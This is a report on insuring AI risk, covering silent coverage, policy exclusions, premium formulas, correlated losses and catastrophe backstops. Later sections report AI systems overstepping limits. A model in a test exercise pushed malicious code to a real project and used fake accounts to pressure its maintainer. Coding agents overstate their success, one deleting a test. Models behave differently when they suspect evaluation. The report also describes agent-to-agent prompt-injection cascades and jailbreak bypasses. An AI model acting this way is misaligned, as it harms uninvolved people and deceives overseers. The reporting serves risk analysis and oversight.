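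### The precedent of silent cyber coverage

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Most of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on older property policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lloyd's then required that, by 2020, property policies either expressly cover cyber losses or exclude them.

An insurer with silent coverage usually has not charged for the risk and may not know how large it is. If 1,000 accounting firms start using the same AI agent, their insurer's records still show 1,000 ordinary professional liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Since insurers often don't ask their customers about AI, that figure can only be a rough estimate.

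### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed public map of which AI losses insurers say they cover. They listed 55 threats, from false answers to stolen login credentials, and compared each with 26 products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each pairing as affirmative, silent, excluded or having no public position, then discussed their disagreements.

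| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | |

According to the study, insurers specialize in different AI risks. Munich Re concentrates on AI tools that perform worse than promised, while other insurers focus on false answers, copyright or autonomous vehicles. No product expressly covers losses caused by employees who use AI tools without permission.

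Leung and colleagues call their count of affirmative coverage an upper bound because the coders worked mostly from public statements. If a product page named "hallucination" (a false answer that an AI system presents as fact), the coders marked it as affirmative without seeing the contract. The 52.7% therefore does not mean that insurers would pay for half of AI losses.

The choice of products also affects the percentages. Fourteen of the 26 entries were AI products or add-ons, and only six were older types of insurance. A new AI policy with a few dozen buyers counts as much as the whole market for standard cyber insurance. As a result, 27.5% of the positions can be silent while more than 90% of the exposure is silent.

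A companion paper compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may be covering the wrong losses. But companies have little reason to announce that a model is slowly getting worse, and public reports don't show what each incident cost.

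### What companies can buy

Most specialist AI insurance products come from agencies such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which design and sell policies while larger insurers bear the losses.

| Product | What it pays for | Limit and other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI tool performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Sold since 2018, with a limit for each guarantee and a price based on volume |
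| Armilla AI Liability | Liability for model errors and failures of AI agents | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | Liability for an agent's false answers, data leaks and copyright infringement | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Testudo | AI liability of mid-sized companies | On sale since January 2026 with backing from Lloyd's |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems | Includes a program for Uber's autonomous vehicles |
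| Coalition deepfake endorsement | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Announced in December 2025 |

aiSure works differently from the liability policies. Suppose the accounting firm bought its agent from a software company that guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.3%. If the measured rate is 0.5%, the software company owes the firm compensation and Munich Re covers the cost, even if no client has sued. If the rate is 0.2%, the guarantee pays nothing, although one of those errors cost a client $400,000. An error rate is easier to verify than negligence, but the firm would still need liability insurance for the lawsuit.

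Some insurers add AI to existing policies instead. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI coverage into seven product lines in June 2026. The accounting firm might be better off adding AI coverage to its professional liability policy than buying a separate AI policy from another insurer, because the two insurers could each say that the other should pay.

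Few companies appear to have bought specialist AI cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to AI underwriters, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that most have not. Yet over 90% of business leaders in a Geneva Association survey said they needed insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers don't commit anyone to buying, and a company that believes its current policies already cover AI has little reason to buy another.

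### Verisk's exclusions and the broader ones

In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

| Form | What it removes if generative AI is the source |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
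| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under separate product liability policies |

None of these forms affects the accounting firm's $400,000 loss, which general liability insurance would not have paid anyway. They matter more in cases like Wolf River Electric's. The Minnesota company is suing Google because an AI search summary falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit. A smaller business facing such a claim might normally turn to its general liability insurer.

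Other exclusions would affect the accounting firm directly. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. According to the blog Policyholder Pulse, it excludes claims based on or arising out of any actual or alleged use of AI, and claims about what a company says about AI. Leung and colleagues found that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of their 55 threats. They found that Verisk's wording excluded only three, but warned that a broad reading of it could exclude many more.

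The dispute is mainly about how closely AI must be connected to a loss. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. If an accountant makes a mistake in a client's tax return, then uses a chatbot to correct the grammar in the covering letter, an insurer could argue that the claim involves AI even though the chatbot did not cause the loss. Verisk's forms use the phrase "arising out of", which seems to require a closer connection, but courts will have to decide how close.

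Verisk's definition of generative AI may also cause disputes because it includes any trained system that can create "content or responses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system on a production line, which could approve thousands of faulty goods before anyone noticed. Most people wouldn't call that system generative AI, but an insurer might say that "approved" is a response.

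Lyons's example also helps explain why insurers want exclusions. A faulty system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, whereas a human inspector makes separate mistakes, and insurers did not allow for this when they set their prices. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports an objection from executives of Marsh, a broker that earns its money by arranging insurance. They say that separating AI from other causes will become impractical as businesses use it for nearly everything. This objection is strong against absolute exclusions, but much weaker against an exclusion for a particular loss, such as one caused by a fault in a model that thousands of customers share.

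More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April 2026. These figures show how many insurers want the option to exclude AI losses, but not how many customers have lost coverage. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, notes that some of the groups have not put their exclusions into effect. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own immediately, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral. Customers mostly learn of an exclusion when they renew their policies, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked their coverage.

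No court appears to have ruled on Verisk's wording yet. In December 2026 Lyons still described the disputes as a future problem, and in October Marsh's chief executive spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". American consumers filed some 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% on 2024, but many AI lawsuits are against a few large developers, and a lawsuit can take years to produce an insurance payment.

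### How an insurer could set a price

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, gives a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells this insurance and maintains the standard that its customers are audited against. The formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the agent. It then adjusts for the type of system, the industry and the chance that one fault will affect many customers. A simpler version adds the last item separately:

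premium = (cost per claim × chance of a claim per use × number of uses + load for correlated loss) / (1 − share for expenses and profit)

As an example with invented figures, suppose the accounting firm's agent has 2 million conversations a year. In a test of 5,000 realistic conversations, it gives 10 seriously wrong answers, or 0.2%. The insurer estimates that one such answer in 200 leads to a claim, and that the average claim costs $15,000. It also estimates a 0.5% chance each year that a fault in the underlying model will lead it to pay the policy's full $10 million limit. That adds $50,000 to the expected loss, and the insurer charges double that amount because the same fault would affect its other customers.

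The firm then adds a filter that checks answers against the tax code, and a second test of 5,000 conversations finds only four wrong answers.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the test | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Expected claims a year | 20 | 8 |
| Expected cost of those claims | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Load for correlated loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Premium, with 20% for expenses and profit | $500,000 | $275,000 |

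If the load were a multiplier, as in the published formula, the new premium would be $200,000. The filter would then reduce the charge for faults in the underlying model by 60%, even though it might not prevent any of them. Adding the load separately avoids this mistake.

Usage can matter as much as the error rate. If the agent handles 6 million conversations instead of 2 million, the expected cost of ordinary claims before the filter is $900,000, well above the whole premium. Insurers often measure exposure by revenue, but a firm's use of AI can triple while its revenue barely changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests obtaining usage data from model developers, much as car insurers use devices that record driving. This is one of its better proposals, because insurers can count usage easily and without forecasting how AI will develop.

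### What tests and audits add to the price

The test in the example measured how often the agent was wrong, but the insurer also needed to know how often a wrong answer leads to a claim. Testing for claims directly would be impractical at a rate of one in 100,000 conversations, because the insurer would need about 300,000 conversations without a claim to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher.

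Ten errors in 5,000 conversations are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.1% to 0.37%, so the expected cost of ordinary claims could be anywhere from about $140,000 to $550,000. The drop to four errors in the second test might also be due to chance. If the filter had no effect, four or fewer of the 14 errors would still fall in that test about 9% of the time. An insurer should probably ask for a larger test before cutting the price by $225,000.

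Still, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rightly points out, a test examines the agent that the firm uses now, which past claims can't do if the firm has since changed its model. If testers trick an agent into paying out $50,000, the worst loss is at least $50,000, and an attacker with more time might get more. The paper is therefore less convincing when it argues that red teaming can identify the upper limit of a loss. A hard restriction, such as a bank account from which the agent can't withdraw more than $10,000 a day, gives much better evidence of an upper limit on that kind of loss.

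An audit checks whether such restrictions exist and whether anyone can switch them off. AIUC's standard combines yearly audits with quarterly tests, and the paper recommends lower premiums for customers with better controls. It cites as precedents discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. AIUC would benefit if insurers adopted this approach, and it has not published claims data showing that customers who pass its audits have fewer losses.

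The paper's evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. It reports that the best quarter of large American cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the average, and attributes this to choosing customers carefully and giving them security advice. But it ranks insurers by that same share, so the best quarter would pay out less than average even if only luck separated them. A German survey is better evidence. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and 250% across the economy. Insurance may have helped, though the businesses that bought it may already have been more careful.

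### Accidents, attacks and lawsuits

The example concerned an accident, the easiest kind of AI loss to test for because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. If the test conversations resemble real ones, the error rate in the test should be similar to the rate in use. An accident can also cost the company money directly. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, the database's owner bore the immediate loss. Liability insurance would pay only if someone else suffered a loss and made a claim.

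Misuse by outsiders is harder to price. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an e-mail that make the accounting firm's agent send a client false bank details. Cyber insurance may pay if this counts as unauthorized access, but Leung and colleagues found it unclear whether it does, because the criminal never logged in. A crime policy might apply instead. Coalition's deepfake endorsement has a similar gap. It pays for the response to a deepfake, but coverage for the stolen money may depend on the wording of a crime policy.

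A test can estimate how often such an attack works, but not how often criminals will try it. If there are 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $30,000, the expected loss is $300,000 a year. If word spreads that the attack works and attempts rise to 2,000 a year, the expected loss rises to $3 million, even though the agent hasn't changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. It also notes that insurance can encourage crime, for example when criminals expect an insurer to pay a ransom.

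The firm's legal liability depends on the courts as well as on the agent's mistakes. A ruling that made it easier for clients to sue over automated advice might raise the share of wrong answers that lead to claims from one in 200 to one in 67. The firm's ordinary claims would then triple to about $900,000 a year, even if the agent made no more mistakes. The ruling would affect every similar policy at once, so an insurer couldn't reduce this risk by selling to more accounting firms. Good records of tests and controls might help the firm defend itself, but American courts would rarely treat a certificate as proof that the firm had been careful.

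An insurer should therefore estimate losses from accidents, attacks and lawsuits separately before adding them up. One event can belong to more than one category. If a successful attack on the accounting firm leads to a lawsuit from the client, for example, the insurer should count the client's loss only once.

### Whether a premium reveals the risk

Insurers' prices can overstate the AI losses they expect, even though insurers lose money if they charge too little, because a premium can include more than expected losses, expenses and profit. An outsider who saw the accounting firm's original premium of $500,000 and knew that 20% went on expenses and profit would calculate an expected loss of $400,000. The insurer's own estimate was $350,000, because half of the load was a charge for taking correlated risk. The nuclear insurers' prices may also have reflected a minimum charge.

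The outsider also couldn't tell what kind of loss the insurer expected. An expected loss of $400,000 a year could come from about 27 claims of $15,000 each or from a 4% chance of losing the full $10 million. A regulator might ignore the first risk and worry a great deal about the second.

Competition can hide the risk further. If the insurer cuts its price by 30% to win customers in a new market, the premium falls to $350,000 and the implied loss to $280,000, although the agent hasn't changed. An exclusion has the same effect. If the policy doesn't cover faults in the underlying model, the insurer can drop the load and charge $375,000. Someone comparing only the prices might think the firm with the exclusion had a safer agent, when it had bought less insurance.

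AI premiums, like the nuclear insurers' prices, give no information about catastrophes. Most specialist AI policies have limits of $50 million or less, and a $1 billion loss costs the insurer no more than one that just reaches the limit.

The difference between two prices from the same insurer is more useful. If an insurer offers identical coverage for $500,000 without a filter and $275,000 with one, it presumably believes the filter works. But the insurer could be mistaken, or could be using the discount to attract customers who seem careful.

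Claims would be better evidence than prices, but there are few to examine. Leung and colleagues found no published record of how losses developed over time for any of the AI products they studied, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling AI liability cover for less than two years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that American regulators require insurers to report their AI premiums and claims separately, as they already do for cyber insurance. In the example, one year's results would reveal a large error in the estimate of 20 ordinary claims, but 20 years without a fault in the underlying model would do little to confirm the estimated 0.5% annual chance of one.

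## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

If a thousand accounting firms used the same faulty AI model, they could all make claims in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. It undermines pooling, in which the many customers who have no loss in a given year pay for the few who do.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether the claims are independent or all have the same cause. The table assumes that investors want an extra 5% a year for money the insurer holds ready to pay claims.

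| | Independent claims | One cause triggers every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | $4–16 million (96% of years) | Nothing (99% of years) |
| Chance of losing more than $20 million | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Money the insurer holds ready | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of holding it | $1 million | $50 million |
| Price of each policy, before expenses | $11,000 | $60,000 |

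Few customers would pay $60,000 a year to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. Selling more policies doesn't help either if one cause can trigger every claim, because with 10,000 policies the worst loss grows to $10 billion. If the policies were independent, selling that many would reduce the standard deviation of the yearly loss from about 31% of the expected loss to 10%.

A small shared risk is easy to miss. Suppose each policy has a 0.9% chance of an independent loss each year, and there is a 0.1% chance of an event that hits all 1,000 policies. The expected loss is still $10 million, and the 1-in-200-year loss is about $18 million. But once in 1,000 years on average, the insurer owes $1 billion.

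### A faulty model, a court ruling and a cascade

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes single points of failure, shared outside triggers, and cascades among interacting systems. An insurer needs a different way to limit each.

A single point of failure is a supplier or product that many customers depend on. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the updated model sycophantic. Every business using it had this problem at the same time. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce.

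Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. The 80% figure is probably rough, because the same paper says that nobody systematically tracks dependence on these three developers. If 270 of the insurer's 1,000 customers used one developer's model, a fault that cost each of them $1 million would cost the insurer $270 million. If its customers know which models their software uses, an insurer can limit this loss by counting customers per developer, much as it counts buildings within 250 meters of a landmark.

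Most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another developer. This works well in an outage, which software can detect immediately, but much less well when a model gives plausible wrong answers, because nothing prompts the switch. If many companies switched at once, they could also overload the other developers.

A court ruling, such as one that made it easier to sue over automated advice, can raise losses for every AI developer's customers at once. An insurer could raise its prices at the next renewal, but would still owe claims on policies it had already sold. American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of unexpected changes in legal doctrine. Insurers can reduce this risk by selling policies in several countries, but this would give them little protection against a fault in a model that businesses use worldwide.

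In a cascade, one system's behavior changes what others do. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Stock-trading programs have also caused sudden crashes by reacting to one another's sales.

An attack can also spread as a cascade. Suppose a criminal sends an AI agent a message with hidden instructions that make it pass them on to other companies' agents. If each infected agent infects 0.8 others on average, one infected agent leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, including the first. At 0.95 the total is 20, and above 1 the attack can spread until there are no agents left to infect. An insurer that tested each agent separately might miss this risk, because the total depends on how the agents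 are connected. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full time.

For now, insurers rely on low limits and on exclusions, such as those for large outages at a model developer. In the 1,000-policy example, excluding the shared cause would save the insurer from a $1 billion loss, but its customers would bear that loss.

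### How much cover AI developers can buy

A model developer is a single point of failure for its customers, and it has trouble buying enough insurance for itself. In October 2025 Insurance Journal carried a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another source said the figure was much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that it was far too little for the lawsuits OpenAI might lose. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model developers. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, so $300 million of cover would be 0.5% of that total.

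OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive helps a company save for a loss, but the company still bears the loss.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 was five times OpenAI's disputed maximum insurance cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not pay all of it. The dispute was about copyright, not an accident or an attack, but other developers share the risk. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that the settlement left the legal question open and that OpenAI and Meta face similar claims. One ruling could therefore be expensive for several developers.

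On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic also warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

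Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance, since Anthropic knows what it has been able to buy. Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. If a developer made such promises to 1,000 customers and a fault cost each of them $1 million, the developer could owe the whole $1 billion.

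### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses four ways to cover losses too large for ordinary insurance.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who has reason to model the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by developers | All the member developers | The members, since each pays for the others' accidents |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the size of the bond | Investors, mainly before they buy |
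| Mandatory cover with defined liability | The developer through premiums, and its insurer up to a limit | The insurer |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above a private layer | The government, and insurers for the private layer |

Suppose five AI developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and each has a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing $10 billion. If they share losses equally, each pays $2 billion per accident in about 5% of years, instead of $10 billion in 1% of years. Each also has a good reason to check the others' precautions. But if one ruling or a common flaw costs all five $10 billion at once, each owes as much as it would have without the mutual. A mutual for AI developers therefore needs outside reinsurance more than one with hundreds of dissimilar members would.

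Catastrophe bonds bring in outside money, which investors provide in advance, so their ability to pay is not in doubt. This makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some researchers hope to use bond prices to infer how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. However, developers know far more about their models than investors do, and the price would include a reward for taking the risk, as it did for the World Bank's pandemic bonds. The contract would also have to define an AI catastrophe. A bond that paid after any cyberattack causing more than $10 billion in insured losses would avoid arguments about AI's role, but its price would be less useful for estimating AI risk.

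Mandatory cover works best if the law makes clear who owes what. Under strict liability, a developer pays for certain harms even if it was careful. The law can also make one company solely responsible to victims, so that the insurers of its suppliers and customers don't all have to prepare for the same claim. These rules make losses easier to predict, but a law could still require an amount of cover, such as $50 billion, that no insurer will sell.

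Governments often help after a disaster whether or not they promised to. If they promise help in advance, they can ask for something in return, such as premiums or security standards. Governments could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of AI models. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate their losses from AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would cost little and could begin before Congress agreed to pay for anything.

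### The American nuclear model

The United States combines several of these remedies for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. The table shows roughly how the Act's layers would apply to a hypothetical $20 billion accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $20 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | Private insurers | $0.5 billion |
| Next $13 billion | The nuclear industry collectively | $13 billion |
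| Anything above that | The government | $6.5 billion |

The middle layer gives the owner of a safe plant a reason to care about dangerous plants elsewhere. Nuclear companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which employs engineers and inspects plants.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts this system, which has earned the government modest revenue, with the free federal terrorism backstop, which appears to have made insurers less careful. But the revenue doesn't show that nuclear companies pay enough for the government's promise. Damage claims after Three Mile Island came to far less than $500 million, so the accident didn't test the upper layers.

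The middle layer would be harder to copy for AI. The nuclear industry can divide $13 billion among dozens of reactors, but five AI developers splitting the same sum would owe $2.6 billion each. They might have to pay just as the accident drove away their customers and investors.

### Whether insurers can make developers safer

In December 2025, Cristian Trout argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance could prevent some AI catastrophes as well as pay for them. Trout finished the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

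The argument starts with companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

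If the law required $100 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $100 million. If the insurer waived this premium for developers who took the precaution, the precaution would be worth its $50 million cost. But if the insurer couldn't tell who had taken it, a developer would pay the same premium either way and lose nothing in an accident. The precaution would then save the developer nothing, compared with $20 million without insurance. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

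Realistic limits on cover weaken the incentive to take the precaution. With $1 billion of cover, the precaution would save the insurer $1 million a year in expected claims and save the developer $20 million, which is still well below the precaution's cost. A real premium would also include the cost of holding $1 billion ready, so the discount could be much larger if the insurer trusted the precaution enough to hold less.

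Besides adjusting prices, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it or pay for safety research, as American car insurers do by funding crash tests. If developers needed insurance to operate, an insurer could stop a reckless developer by refusing to cover it, even if the policy were for only $1 billion. This power seems a stronger argument for Trout's proposal than the premium. Trout also cites research by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce environmental damage from drilling. This is encouraging, but drilling accidents, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough for insurers to learn from.

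Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS says it took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a way to check customers' security well enough to make those customers safer. Skeptics of Trout's view also point to insurers that encouraged box-checking or helped customers keep damaging information out of lawsuits. An AI insurer could have the same incentive to help hide information, because a frank accident report may help victims win in court.

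Competition can also push prices too low. An insurer that charged half the proper price for a rare catastrophe might not discover its mistake for decades and could take customers from more careful rivals in the meantime. Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement with its own captive insurer. A single mutual would have no rivals to undercut it, but its owners would still want low premiums, and taxpayers or victims would bear any loss the owners couldn't pay.

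The argument also applies more to accidents than to attacks. Trout accepts that insurance can't restrain people who intend harm, and writes that insurers "will never replace the police". An insurer could still press a developer to improve its safeguards against terrorists if courts would hold the developer liable for someone else's attack. Otherwise, the insurer would expect no claim and have little reason to ask.

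Some harms can't be compensated. Money can't bring back people who die in an epidemic, though it can support their families, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. For such harms, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. A court could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen. This would give developers and their insurers a reason to prevent catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, but the court would need to estimate that probability. Such damages would also make liability harder to insure, which is why other scholars want to limit or ban them.

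## Conditions these methods need and whether AI meets them

A court that charged a developer for a near miss would need a probability, and would probably have to take it from the kinds of model that insurers and governments already use. The case for applying those models to AI rests on five premises:

1. Analysts can list the important scenarios, and the people and property exposed to them.
2. Analysts can calculate the consequences of an event without knowing what its cause was trying to achieve.
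3. Defenders can observe attempts or restrain them.
4. Conditions change slowly compared with how often analysts update the risk model.
5. Losses are bounded enough for averages and capital figures to be useful.

Hurricanes meet all five conditions fairly well. Whether AI meets them depends on the kind of harm. A business's AI agent may make ordinary mistakes, like the accounting firm's agent that gives wrong tax advice. People may use AI in a severe attack, such as the release of an engineered virus. Or an AI system may pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended.

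| Premise | Routine failure | Severe human misuse | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and exposures | Mostly holds | Holds in part | Weak |
| Consequences separate from intent | Holds | Mostly holds | Weak |
| Attempts seen or restrained | Mostly holds | Closed models only, and in part | Holds in part |
| Slow change | Fails, but new data arrive quickly | Fails | Fails |
| Bounded losses | Holds up to the policy limit | Depends on the attack | Fails |

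### Events and victims missing from the list

Analysts can list most routine failures because researchers have collected more than 3,000 public reports of AI incidents. Lists of severe attacks have larger gaps. SaferAI's nine scenarios are all cyberattacks, and Righetti's estimate for engineered viruses leaves out anthrax and state programs. Analysts can add scenarios to fill these gaps, but attackers may still choose something nobody has listed. Insurers also often don't know which AI models their customers use, but they can ask at the next renewal.

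An incident in July 2026 shows why the third case is harder. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. The attempt failed and AISI found no real harm, but an analyst listing who might be harmed by a test on a simulated network would have been unlikely to include the maintainer.

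### Damage that depends on the goal

The second premise holds for routine failures, because a deleted database costs its owner the same whatever the reason for the deletion. It mostly holds for human attacks too. An epidemiologist can estimate how many people a given virus would kill if released in a given city without knowing the attacker's politics. Goals matter more when the attacker keeps making decisions during the attack. For example, a ransomware gang has a reason to let victims who pay recover their data, but a state trying to sabotage those victims does not.

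An AI system can keep making decisions for as long as it runs, so an analyst who knew exactly what access it had gained would still not know how large the loss would be. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, a system pursuing only the exercise's hidden data might have stopped once it found the data, while one pursuing money or computing power could have used the same access for months.

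### What developers can count

Businesses can observe routine failures in their own records. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding agent sessions, some public and some from the research organization Transluce. Agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. An insurer could use such rates, though the difference between the two groups suggests that it should measure each customer separately.

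The closest thing to a record of attempted AI misuse is what developers publish about the accounts they close. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams or propaganda campaigns. In 2026 Guru and colleagues sorted a year of Anthropic's cases by stage of attack.

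These reports show what attackers use AI for and sometimes how often they succeed, which benchmarks can't show. But they don't give the total number of attempts. If a developer finds 40 cases, there were 50 attempts at a detection rate of 80%, or 400 at a rate of 10%. The frequency of theft and espionage is also a poor guide to how often someone will try to start an epidemic.

Developers can't see misuse of open-weight models, because the conversations never reach them. Websites that host the weights can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a thousand customers. A fall in one company's misuse cases could therefore just mean that criminals have switched to open-weight models.

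Developers of closed models can also restrain misuse, but imperfectly. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. The time needed to find a general method of bypassing them rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which helps against casual users but is only a small obstacle to a patient group. Woo's argument that governments control terrorism also relied partly on the risk that accomplices would talk, and an AI model could replace some accomplices.

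Developers have far better records of what their own models do. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. After discovering a fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts for more. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four and nothing else as serious. Police cannot search their suspects' past behavior this thoroughly. But Anthropic's first search had missed the fourth incident, which dated from January.

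Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything real, so the four incidents among them do not amount to a rate. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's exercise. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). To use either figure, a modeler would need to know how often models in ordinary use get a similar opportunity.

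### Tests that the model recognizes

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a roof fails at the same wind speed whether or not an engineer is testing it. Recent models often suspect that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

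Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of all the runs. If its suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, 1% is a reasonable estimate for similar situations in real use. But if it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, all the misbehavior falls in the remaining 4% of runs, and the rate in those runs is 25%. Similarly, a thousand runs without misbehavior would normally put the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If we can count only the 40 runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, the bound rises to about 7%.

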